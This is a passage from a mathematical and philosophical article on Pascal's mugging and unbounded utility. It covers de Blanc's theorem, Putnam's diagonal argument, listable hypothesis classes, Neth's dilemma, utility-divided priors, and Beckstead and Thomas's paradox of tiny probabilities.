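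These conditions force utility to be bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps of a history would leave utility without an upper limit. The same would hold for the second step after that one, and for every later step. Following these steps forever would give an infinite history along which the possible utilities never converge to a finite value, which contradicts continuity. De Blanc's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the utility functions for which Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists. Continuity excludes, for example, a utility function that counts the happy days before the first unhappy one and assigns 0 to a history in which every day is happy. This function is computably unbounded with only two possible perceptions per day, but it isn't continuous at the history in which every day is happy.

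Continuity keeps expected utility finite and also rules out cases where utility is bounded but no optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time at which it presses. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting another step is always better, so no policy is optimal.

Much of Wyeth and Hutter's paper concerns the missing probability in semimeasures. It can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, in which case finite histories need their own utilities. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. For bounded utilities, the agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. The resulting value is lower semicomputable if the utility function and the environment are, whereas the value under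 the death interpretation may not be when rewards can be negative. If the utility function is non-negative but has no upper limit, the integral they use to calculate this value is still well defined, but it can be infinite.

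## Computable priors over a smaller class of hypotheses

De Blanc's theorem applies to priors that keep every total computable function that fits the evidence. De Blanc mentions considering fewer hypotheses as one way to avoid the result. If an algorithm can list the remaining hypotheses, it can also calculate a prior over them, and with suitable weights every action has a finite expected utility. However, some computable worlds then start with probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

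### Putnam's diagonal argument

Every computable prior over sequences fails to learn some computable pattern, whichever hypotheses it keeps. Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. Its values should be computable, and if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability it gives the correct next observation should eventually rise above one half and stay there. He proved that no formula meets both conditions.

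In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which uses the same construction as the proof that M is not computable. An algorithm builds a sequence by writing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or a 0 if both are equally likely. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns this computable sequence.

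Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. After n bits, of which a were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (a + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. It starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is a 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The sequence continues as 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit more than an even chance. A predictor that takes the previous bit into account would learn this pattern, but there is another computable sequence that it can't learn.

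An algorithm that only approximates probabilities may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly one half. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, allows for a small error ε in each estimate, so the chosen bit has a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. If ε is 0.01, the first n bits together have a probability of at most 0.51^n, which is below one in a million after 21 bits, and the whole sequence has probability zero.

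For priors over whole numbers, the loss is milder. A computable prior such as 1/(n(n+1)) leaves out no positive whole number, but Hutter proves that no computable prior P has dominance. He divides the numbers into blocks, with block k running from 2^(k−1) to 2^k − 1. Block k has 2^(k−1) members, so P gives at least one of them a probability of 1/2^(k−1) or less. Another prior, Q, gives that number a probability of 1/(k(k+1)). For the number chosen in block 30, Q's probability is at least 577,000 times P's, and the ratio grows without limit in later blocks. Losing dominance has a benefit here, because a prior with dominance always has an infinite mean.

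For each computable hypothesis, some computable prior can learn it, but no computable prior can learn all of them. Putnam thought that scientists avoid this problem by proposing hypotheses over time and accepting the earliest one consistent with the data, so they eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No algorithm could produce every computable hypothesis and nothing else, and a Bayesian given the same supply would do just as well as the scientists.

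Weaker standards of computability don't help much. Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's construction to predictors whose probabilities an algorithm can only approximate from below. The construction builds a sequence by writing ones until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half, then writing a 0 and starting again. If the estimate never gets that high, the predictor has failed to learn a sequence of ones. Otherwise, the resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely many times. The Solomonoff prior learns every computable sequence, but its predictions are only limit-computable. For any limit-computable predictor, a similar construction gives a limit-computable sequence that it never learns.

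### Classes that an algorithm can list

Here, a class of functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … is listable if a single algorithm, given any i and x, always halts and outputs fᵢ(x). Every function in such a class is therefore total.

The primitive recursive functions are one example. Their programs may use loops only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, so they always halt. An algorithm can recognise such programs from their text and list them in order of length. The programs can compute sums, products, powers and towers of exponents.

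A larger class consists of the functions that a fixed theory, such as Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), can prove total. An algorithm can list programs for these functions by searching through all possible proofs and adding a program whenever it finds a proof that the program halts on every input. Every program on the list will halt on every input as long as the theory never proves this of a program that doesn't.

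A third option is to set a time limit, such as 2^x steps on input x, and to count the output as 0 if a program hasn't finished by then. Every program then computes a total function, including programs that would otherwise never halt. (The speed prior penalises running time gradually instead of imposing a cut-off.)

Every listable class leaves out the function

g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1.

An algorithm can compute g(i) by computing fᵢ(i) and adding one, so g is total and computable. But g differs from every fᵢ at input i, so it is not on the list. For example, if the list begins with x + 1, x² and 2^x, then g begins with 2, 2 and 5. Sterkenburg (2026) uses this function in *Solomonoff Induction* to show that no algorithm can list exactly the total computable functions. If we added g to the list, the new list would have its own diagonal function.

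### Why a smaller class is not enough

A listable class can still give infinite expected utilities. Suppose the hypotheses are the primitive recursive programs in order of length, the i-th program has weight 2^(−i), and the utility of an output n is n. Using simple loops, infinitely many of these programs output a number larger than 2^i, where i is the program's place in the list. Each of them adds more than 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

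Let h₁(x) = 2^x. To get h₂(x), start from 1 and apply h₁ x times. To get h₃(x), start from 1 and apply h₂ x times, and so on. At x = 3, the values are

h₁(3) = 8, h₂(3) = 16, h₃(3) = 65,536,

and h₄(3) is a tower of 65,536 twos. In arrow notation, hₘ(3) is 2↑…↑3 with m arrows.

Computing hₘ₊₁ takes only one more loop than computing hₘ. Suppose each loop takes 100 bits, so that a program that ignores its input and outputs hₘ(3) is 100m bits long. Fewer than 2^(100m+1) programs are no longer than this, so the program's position in the list is below that number and its weight is at least 2^(−2^(100m+1)). For m = 4, the weight is at least 2^(−2^401), where 2^401 has 121 digits. But h₄(3) is 2 raised to the power of a tower of 65,535 twos, so its product with the weight is far greater than 1. The same is true for every larger m, so infinitely many terms are greater than 1 and expected utility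 diverges at every input.

The values hₘ(3) grow like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function. So the sum also diverges for weights of the form 1/r(i), where r is any primitive recursive function. This is a small-scale version of de Blanc's theorem, with the Ackermann function in place of the busy beaver function. Unlike the busy beaver function, the Ackermann function is computable, so computable weights can shrink fast enough to offset its growth.

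If the time limit depends only on the input, expected utility is finite. In 1,000 steps a program can write at most 1,000 digits, so each input has only finitely many possible outputs. Utility is then bounded at that input, and any weights with a finite sum give a finite expectation.

### Weights that make expected utility finite

For other listable classes, we can make the weights depend on how much utility each function produces. Let U be any computable utility function, with or without an upper limit, and let

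wᵢ = 2^(−i) / (1 + max over j ≤ i of |U(fᵢ(j))|).

To calculate wᵢ, an algorithm runs fᵢ on the inputs 0 to i and finds the utility with the largest absolute value. Every run halts because the class is listable, so the weights are computable.

Now choose any input k. Before we rescale the weights to sum to one, the expected utility of k is the sum of wᵢ · U(fᵢ(k)) over all i. If i is at least k, then k is one of the inputs that the maximum covers, so |U(fᵢ(k))| is no larger than the maximum. Hence

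|wᵢ · U(fᵢ(k))| ≤ 2^(−i) for every i ≥ k.

These terms add up to at most 2^(1−k) in absolute value. The only other terms are the k terms for f₀ to f₍ₖ₋₁₎, and each is finite, so the expected utility of k is finite.

An algorithm can use the same bounds to calculate the expected utility. The weights from wₙ onwards add up to at most 2^(1−n), and the absolute values of the corresponding terms have the same bound if n is at least k. The first 21 terms therefore give both sums to within about one millionth for any input up to 21, and dividing one sum by the other gives the expected utility.

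After making observations, the agent drops every function that disagrees with them and rescales the remaining weights. Dropping terms can't make this series diverge, because the absolute values of its terms also have a finite sum. The formula would give finite expectations over all total computable functions too, but then no algorithm could calculate the weights.

This proof assumes that each hypothesis predicts a definite output. If hypotheses can assign probabilities to outputs, the class must also exclude any hypothesis that has infinite expected utility on its own, such as a St Petersburg gamble.

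### An example with five functions

Suppose the utility of n is n, and the list begins with x + 1, x², 2^x, and then two constant functions, one with value googolplex and the next with value 3↑↑↑3. The table shows what each function contributes at input 3.

| i | fᵢ(x) | Largest output on inputs 0 to i | wᵢ | fᵢ(3) | wᵢ · fᵢ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x + 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | x² | 1 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 |
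| 2 | 2^x | 4 | 1/20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | googolplex | googolplex | about 1/(8 × googolplex) | googolplex | just under 0.125 |
| 4 | 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑3 | about 1/(16 × 3↑↑↑3) | 3↑↑↑3 | just under 0.0625 |

The contributions of the first five functions add up to about 4.84, and their weights add up to about 0.8. All later functions together add at most 0.0625 to each sum. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the expected utility at input 3 is between 5.6 and 6.2. With plain weights of 2^(−i), the fourth function alone would have contributed an eighth of a googolplex.

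Suppose the agent then tests input 2 and observes a 4. Only x² and 2^x fit among these five functions. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/20, so x² is five times as probable as 2^x. If we ignore the later functions, the expected utility at input 3 is now 2.65/0.3, or about 8.8.

In the running case, let input 0 mean keeping the five dollars and input 1 mean paying the stranger. Suppose the stranger's story is function f₁₀₀₀, which predicts a googolplex lives saved at input 1 and none at any other input. The story then adds less than 2^(−1000) lives to the value of paying, and it would add no more even if the stranger promised 3↑↑↑3 lives. As before, however, such a small weight greatly raises the limit on errors if the story is true.

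This result depends on how we number the actions. Suppose that paying is input 5,000 instead. The weight of f₁₀₀₀ depends only on its outputs at inputs 0 to 1,000, which are all zero, so the story keeps its full weight of 2^(−1000). Paying then has the same enormous, though finite, expected benefit as under the Solomonoff prior, and the passer-by still hands over the money. If there are only finitely many actions, taking the maximum over all of them solves the problem, because each function fᵢ then contributes at most 2^(−i) to the value of any action. With infinitely many actions, an agent can have finite expected utilities and still be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

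### Worlds outside the class

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose a stranger really does save hₘ(3) lives on each day m. This rule is computable, but it grows too fast to be primitive recursive. A passer-by who considers only primitive recursive functions will always have some hypotheses that fit the record so far, because a program can store any finite record as a table. But each of these hypotheses will eventually fail, and he can never come to believe the stranger's rule because he gave it a prior probability of zero.

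Even the Solomonoff prior excludes worlds that no algorithm can generate. Sterkenburg points out that treating it as fully general means assuming that nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as Schervish knows, nature isn't subject to the computational limits that statisticians face. Using a smaller class of hypotheses requires a stronger assumption of the same kind.

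A prior can also predict reasonably well in a world that it excludes. Sterkenburg treats each hypothesis as a predictor and measures its performance by log loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits if the predictor gave probability q to what happened. A weighted average of the predictors never has a total loss more than log₂(1/w) bits above that of a predictor with weight w. The limit on errors is also log₂(1/w), but this guarantee applies to every sequence, including those that no predictor in the class predicts perfectly. The guarantee is only useful if some predictor in the class does well, and the best predictor for Putnam's sequence is outside the class.

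The loss seems small for ordinary prediction. No computer has run for 10^100 steps, so a class with that time limit could match every prediction that anyone has calculated by computer. The exclusions matter more for decisions about very large outcomes, because a class of slow-growing functions rules out the worlds where the stakes grow fastest. The passer-by would have only one reason to be certain that the stranger won't keep saving hₘ(3) lives each day, which is the limit on the kind of loops the passer-by's hypotheses may use.

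A larger class can include that stranger's rule, hₘ(3). For example, the class of functions that Peano arithmetic proves total contains it, because Peano arithmetic proves that the Ackermann function is total. Enlarging the class also does little harm to prediction. If the old class keeps half of the total weight and the new hypotheses share the other half, the limit on errors for each old hypothesis rises by at most one. Expected utilities stay finite if they were finite for each half.

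Stronger theories, such as the ZF axioms for set theory, add faster-growing functions, but we have to trust the theory more. If the theory wrongly proves that some program always halts, the calculation of that program's weight may never finish. There is no largest listable class, because every such class leaves out its own diagonal function.

### Neth's dilemma

Another approach is to keep the Solomonoff prior as an ideal and use a computable approximation to it. For example, we could stop searching for programs after a fixed time and use the shortest ones found. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that using computable approximations weakens the usual defence against the charge that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

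The defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. The Solomonoff priors for any two machines dominate each other, so they give probability zero to the same events. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that, with more evidence, the largest difference between the probabilities two such priors give to any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both priors give probability zero.

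Computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior are not guaranteed to converge with one another as evidence accumulates. Neth assumes that an approximation should be a probability distribution, because otherwise the agent could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Putnam's argument then implies that each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when two priors differ in this way, at least one of them must give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

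For example, suppose Ann's prior treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, so it gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros. Bob's prior gives probability one-half to an endless run of zeros and one-half to a fair coin. After 20 zeros, Bob is about 99.9999% sure that the zeros will go on forever, while Ann still gives this probability zero, and further zeros widen the gap.

Neth's dilemma is that defenders of Solomonoff prediction can't rely on both convergence and approximation. If they use computable approximations, choosing different machines may lead to permanent disagreement, and so may approximating the prior for a single machine in different ways. If they insist on convergence, they have to use a prior that nobody can compute.

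One reply is to accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. Neth answers that these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, which is the kind of assumption that Solomonoff prediction is meant to avoid. Someone who has already chosen a listable class makes this assumption openly. Any two priors that give positive weight to exactly the functions in that class give probability zero to the same events. They therefore almost surely converge, even if their weights wᵢ come from different utility functions.

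Another reply is that an agent can have the Solomonoff prior itself and use approximations only to estimate and report its probabilities. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but he doubts that a person or a machine can have a prior that no algorithm can compute. Whether they can depends on what it takes for an agent to have a particular prior, which he leaves open.

Neth says his argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who think that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions and so are not surprised by permanent disagreement. The theorem about polarisation guarantees only that polarisation has a probability above zero, and that probability may be very small. If Bob had given the endless run of zeros a prior probability of 2^(−1000), he would have been almost certain that he would come to agree with Ann.

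Sterkenburg agrees with Neth that a computable approximation loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, and that this ability is the main reason to admire the Solomonoff prior. He adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the prior for some choice of machine and time limit. Advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior therefore gives little guidance, and he thinks it is more useful to examine a particular method's assumptions.

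## Priors that divide a hypothesis's weight by its stakes

In the 2011 discussion of de Blanc's theorem, one commenter proposed a simple way out. Number the possible outcomes, and give outcome n the probability

p(n) = 2^(−n) / U(n),

where U(n) is its utility. However large U(n) is, the outcome then adds only 2^(−n) to expected utility. This removes the mismatch that *Pascal’s Mugging*, the post that gave the problem its name, describes: a program's utility can grow much faster than its prior probability shrinks.

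The proposal met two objections. One was that these probabilities don't add up to one, which is easily fixed by dividing each by their total. The other was that the hypotheses are programs, and a program may never halt. U(n) is then undefined, but p(n) still has to be some number. A computable utility function doesn't solve this, because a program that never halts gives it no output to evaluate.

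### A prior over every total function

The proposal works if a program has no weight until it halts. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be a list of all programs. To find the weight of φᵢ, run it on the inputs 0 to i. The weight stays at zero while any of these runs continues. Once they have all halted, it becomes

wᵢ = 2^(−i) / (1 + max over j ≤ i of |U(φᵢ(j))|).

The proof of finite expected utility for listable classes carries over.

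This prior has full support, because the program for a total function halts on every input and so gets positive weight. The weights are lower semicomputable, since an algorithm can start its estimate of each one at zero and raise it at most once, to the true value. Some programs get positive weight even though they fail to halt on a later input, and we can count their missing outputs as 0.

We could calculate the result with a listable class, but we can't here. To find expected utility to within about a millionth, an algorithm would have to determine which of the first 21 programs halt on the inputs that count towards their weights, and no algorithm can settle such questions in general.

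The factor 2^(−i) penalises length much more than the Solomonoff prior does, but the proof doesn't need it. We can use 2^(−L) for a self-delimiting program of L bits, because these factors also have a finite sum. If there are only finitely many actions, such as keeping the five dollars and paying the stranger, we can also run each program on exactly those actions. The weight is then

w = 2^(−L) / (1 + N),

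where N is the largest absolute utility that the program predicts for any of the actions. N measures the stakes if the hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis adds at most 2^(−L) to the expected utility of any action, and all of them together add at most 1 before we rescale the weights to sum to one. In what follows, the utility-divided prior is this version.

The prior meets every condition of de Blanc's theorem except one. De Blanc requires each hypothesis to have a value at every input, which we can ensure by filling in zeros, and he allows hypotheses that no algorithm can compute. But he also requires a total computable function ρ that sets a positive lower limit on the weight of every total function, and this prior has no such function. If it did, a program that predicts utility u for paying would have a weight of at least ρ but below 1/u, so u would have to be less than 1/ρ. We could then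 calculate an upper limit on the utility of any program's output before knowing whether the program halts, which de Blanc's lemma about the largest outputs of programs shows is impossible.

The prior gives up dominance, because a prior with dominance would have an infinite expected utility. Before rescaling, the hypotheses with stakes of T or more have a total weight of at most 1/T, however many there are and however short their programs. If the utilities in some world followed the distribution c/n², whose mean is infinite, this prior would underestimate the probabilities of the largest utilities by a factor that grows without limit as the utilities increase.

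### The price in evidence

Dividing a hypothesis's weight by 1 + N raises the limit on prediction errors from L to L + log₂(1 + N). The hypothesis also needs log₂(1 + N) more bits of evidence, where one bit doubles its odds.

| Stakes N | Extra bits of evidence |
|---|---|
| 8 billion lives | 33 |
| A trillion lives | 40 |
| 10^100 lives | 332 |
| A googolplex lives | 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3↑↑↑3 lives | more than a googolplex |

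The upper rows require little evidence. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects to a related proposal, which sets the prior probability of affecting X people at 1/X. A solution to global warming would benefit the many generations to come, so the proposal seems to imply that humanity's chance of achieving anything is one in hundreds of billions or worse. That would be absurd as a final probability, but as a prior it takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome, and a few years of temperature measurements contain far more than that.

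Even 332 bits of evidence may not be enough to support a promise to save 10^100 lives. Suppose the stranger correctly calls 332 coin tosses in advance. Each correct call doubles the odds that he can foresee coin tosses. But the hypothesis that he can foresee them and will save nobody predicts the same calls, and its weight is not divided by large stakes. The calls therefore leave the odds between these two hypotheses at about 10^100 to one against the promise, and only evidence about whether he will save lives can change them.

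Even that evidence has a slow effect. Suppose the stranger has saved one life on each of the past 1,000 days, and that the stakes of a hypothesis include every life it says he will save. The hypothesis that he will continue until he reaches a million lives then has a divisor 1,000 times as large as the hypothesis that he stops today. If the programs are equally long, the passer-by should think he is 1,000 times less likely to reach a million than to stop today. The prior divides by the absolute value of the stakes, so it also gives less weight to large disasters. Someone with this prior would expect an epidemic to end sooner than its course so far suggests.

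For a googolplex, the passer-by would need more bits of evidence than there are atoms in the observable universe. The story has a positive probability, so in principle he could learn that it is true, but no one could collect that much evidence.

### Expected utility after evidence arrives

Evidence can't make a finite expected utility infinite. Let D be the data, with prior probability P(D) > 0, and fix an action. If P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h and U(h) is the utility it predicts for the action, then

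E(|U| given D) = Σ P(h) · P(D given h) · |U(h)| / P(D) ≤ E|U| / P(D).

The inequality holds because P(D given h) is never more than 1, so replacing it with 1 can only increase the sum.

This limit can be very large. A particular record of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 2^(−1000), so if E|U| was one life beforehand, the limit afterwards is about 10^301 lives. Large increases in E|U| are improbable, at least under the prior. The new expectation, averaged over all the data that might arrive, equals the old one, so the chance that the data will raise it by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c.

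For the utility-divided prior there is a more useful limit. Let S be the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that fit the data. Suppose one ordinary explanation, with stakes N₀, accounts for a share s of that sum. Each program contributes at most 2^(−L) to the expected utility of an action, so all the programs that fit contribute at most S. Their weights add up to at least s · S/(1 + N₀), which is the weight of the ordinary explanation alone. Therefore

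E(|U| given D) ≤ (1 + N₀) / s.

If the ordinary explanation has 90% of the Solomonoff weight and 10 lives are at stake under it, no action can have an expected value above about 12 lives. The passer-by can therefore safely ignore the stranger, however many lives the stranger claims are at stake.

Long shots become attractive when s is tiny. An 830-bit story about 10^750 lives has a Solomonoff weight of about 10^(−250), and dividing by the stakes reduces it to 10^(−1000). If evidence then raises the story's probability to 10^(−500), the expected benefit is 10^250 lives, so the passer-by should give the stranger everything he owns for a chance of one in 10^500.

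Some people find this as absurd as the original mugging, because they wouldn't pay five dollars for a chance that small of anything. Others reply that the evidence must have been extraordinary. Raising the probability from 10^(−1000) to 10^(−500) takes 1,661 bits, as much as raising it from 10^(−500) to even odds. The reply is stronger than it looks, because someone who had started with the Solomonoff prior would by now be practically certain that the story was true, provided the competing explanations have ordinary stakes. In that case, removing the division by stakes multiplies the story's odds by about 10^750, from one in 10^500 to 10^250 to one in favour.

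### Whether probabilities may depend on values

A natural objection to this prior is that probabilities should track the world, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Suppose a stranger promises to hatch a googolplex songbirds. A woman who loves songbirds divides the story's weight by a googolplex, while her neighbour, who is indifferent to them, doesn't reduce it. They have the same evidence about the stranger's honesty, but their odds differ by a factor of a googolplex. If the woman lost interest in birds, she would have to raise her probability for the story without any new evidence. In theory, enough evidence would bring her odds and her neighbour's together, because both give positive weight to the same functions.

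The odds also depend on the unit of utility. Let hypotheses A and B have programs of the same length, with 1 life at stake in A and 1,000 in B. Measured in lives, the odds are 1,001 to 2 in favour of A, or about 500 to 1. Measured in thousands of lives, they are about 2 to 1. Measured in days of life, at 25,000 days per life, they are about 1,000 to 1. In expected utility theory, the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary because changing them never affects which action is best, but under this prior changing them affects what the agent believes.

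Changing the unit by a factor of c changes any odds by at most a factor of c, which is equivalent to log₂ c bits of program length. The choice of universal machine can easily make a larger difference. The effect of disagreements about values has no such limit, and a prior that suits one utility function may fail for another. If the prior divides by the number of lives N, someone who values N lives at N² still has an infinite expected utility.

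One reply is that a prior is only a way to divide a total weight of one among competing hypotheses, not a judgment of how likely they are, so an agent can divide it according to their length, running time or stakes. This is hard to accept without qualification, because it would also let an agent start out almost certain of any hypothesis, which nobody would consider harmless.

A better reply starts from Leonard Savage's theory of decision, in which calling A more probable than B means preferring to receive a prize if A happens rather than if B does. Probabilities then describe how someone chooses, and giving the stranger's story a probability of 10^(−1000) means deciding not to act on it. But this definition assumes that the prize is worth the same whether A or B happens.

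That assumption matters because only the product of probability and utility affects a choice. Under the utility-divided prior, a hypothesis contributes

[2^(−L) / (1 + N)] × U = 2^(−L) × [U / (1 + N)]

to the expected utility of an action, and moving the divisor from one factor to the other changes nothing. An agent with the Solomonoff prior and the adjusted utility U/(1 + N), which always lies between −1 and 1, would rank all actions in the same way. Evidence multiplies both versions by the same amount, so the two agents would go on choosing alike forever. The adjusted utility is unusual in one respect, since a dollar or a life counts for less under a hypothesis that has more at stake. An ordinary bounded utility function gives an outcome the same value under every hypothesis.

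Anyone who finds this reply convincing should probably keep the Solomonoff prior and adjust the utilities. The agent would make the same choices, and its forecasts would keep the original limit on errors. The songbird lover and her neighbour could then agree about the stranger and disagree only about what to do. Dividing the prior makes sense mainly for someone who thinks that large stakes are a reason to doubt a story, whatever the agent values.

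### A penalty in proportion to the reward

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that probability should fall in exact proportion as the promised reward grows, so that a reward ten times as large is a tenth as probable. If probability falls more slowly than this, a mugger can keep raising his offer until the passer-by accepts.

If the prior probability of a reward falls faster than in proportion to its size, the mugger can split the offer. Instead of asking for $20 once, he asks for a penny 2,000 times, each time promising 1/2,000 of the reward. Small promises are much more believable, so the passer-by may accept them all after refusing the single large offer, although the total cost and reward are the same. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* claims that a proportional penalty prevents this.

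A mugger can gain by splitting one large offer into many small ones if the probability of a reward is inversely proportional to its size. A reward of size R then has probability c/R, so every offer has an expected reward of c. If c is worth a dollar, the passer-by refuses to pay $20 for the large offer but pays a penny for each of 2,000 small ones, and the mugger still gets his $20. Splitting doesn't help the mugger if the probability is instead inversely proportional to the reward per dollar requested. Every dollar then has the same expected return, so the passer-by either accepts all the offers or refuses them all.

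The utility-divided prior handles splitting differently. Each of its hypotheses covers the whole series of 2,000 offers, and that hypothesis's stakes include the rewards from all of them. Accepting every offer therefore gains at most 2^(−L) from each hypothesis, the same limit as for a single payment.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that a proportional penalty makes losses finite even if the agent starts out too trusting. If the agent expects $1.10 back for each dollar, it pays. Each time the mugger fails to deliver, the agent lowers its estimate, and it stops paying once the expected return falls below a dollar. A mugger who delivers can raise the estimate again. The penalty protects the agent this way only against promises it can check. The stranger in the running case offers to save lives by means that nobody can observe, so the agent never sees him fail.

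The same page also proposes a justification for the penalty based on Kolmogorov complexity. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short program in our usual languages but a long one in others, and the page conjectures that the average length over all languages is 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if this were true, it would not support a penalty of 1/N, because a program of N bits has weight 2^(−N), which falls far faster. The page rejects penalties that fall faster than the reward grows. A weight of 1/N corresponds to a program of log₂ N bits, which is about the length of N in binary. A proportional penalty therefore treats every number as if it had no pattern that could shorten its description.

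### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

The utility-divided prior changes an agent's beliefs, but the agent still maximizes expected utility. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that maximizing expected utility causes problems even when the probabilities are given.

In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good trade. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. It fails, and the person dies that night.

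Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for ranking such prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some finite payoff is so large that the small chance of it is better.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

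If a theory isn't timid, a series of exchanges, each an improvement, can reduce the probability of winning from certainty to any level above zero. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Maximizing expected utility is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it does.

By these definitions, someone with a utility-divided prior and an unbounded utility function is reckless. He would make all 50,000 exchanges if he were sure that the devil's tickets worked as advertised, but he isn't sure. Suppose the hypotheses about the tickets have programs of equal length, and he divides the weight for ticket n by 1 + 10^n. The value of ticket n is then proportional to 0.999^n × 10^n/(1 + 10^n).

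| Ticket | Years promised | Advertised probability | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.9082 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.9881 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.9959 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 2 × 10^(−22) |

He makes three exchanges and stops, because he doubts the devil more with each offer. To an observer this looks like timidity, since he refuses ten times as many years over a 0.1% drop in probability. About 166,000 bits of evidence would remove his doubt about the last ticket. The prior therefore makes it unlikely that he will ever believe he is in such a situation, but it doesn't solve the paradox.

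Disbelief has some advantages over timidity, one of which can be shown with a raffle that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the raffle so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the rest save 999 looks like a great improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes in total, a win has a 99% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and a 1% chance of saving none. A timid theory implies that the end of some such series is no better than the beginning, so it must reject at least one of the steps. Someone with a utility-divided prior can accept them all if he has good evidence that the mechanism works.

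Another problem with timid theories is that they make decisions depend on places nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies are already full of good lives, helping people here adds almost nothing. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines this as an argument for fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

The utility-divided prior has a version of the same fault if N counts all the value in the world. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out that some earlier generation invented the records to hide its horrors. If the recorded past is a billion times as valuable as the horrible one, dividing by total value multiplies the odds of the conspiracy by a billion, only because the horrible past has less value.

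The remedy is to divide each hypothesis's weight by N, the difference in utility between the best and worst available actions under that hypothesis. The past and the distant galaxies then no longer affect N, because no action changes them. Differences in expected utility between actions stay finite by the same proof. This version is similar to a leverage penalty, which *Pascal's Muggle* combines with a complexity penalty.

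Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes how to exploit someone who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. He would accept a bet on a twenty-sided die in which he wins a penny on 1 to 19 and loses everything he has on 20. Beckstead and Thomas construct a more careful rule, which uses the very best and very worst outcomes of a prospect only to break ties. It still implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

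People who are unsure which theory of value is right may be unable to avoid recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone maximizes expected utility under this uncertainty, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory he takes seriously ranks it higher, then his utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. One unbounded theory makes the sum unbounded, however little he believes in it. This weakens the case for a cap on utility. It also complicates the utility-divided prior, because the stakes now depend on every moral theory he takes seriously, so learning of a new one could change his beliefs about the stranger.

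### The defence of dogmatism

Philosophers sometimes call it dogmatic to be extremely confident, before seeing any evidence, that one's actions won't have enormous effects. Some people accept the label and defend the view, arguing that we should maximize expected utility and that utility in ethics has no upper limit, since helping twice as many people is twice as good. But we can't compare actions if some of them have infinite expected utility, so they conclude that the prior must give large utilities less weight. They defend relying on such a prior because we will decide well if the world fits it and had no workable method otherwise.

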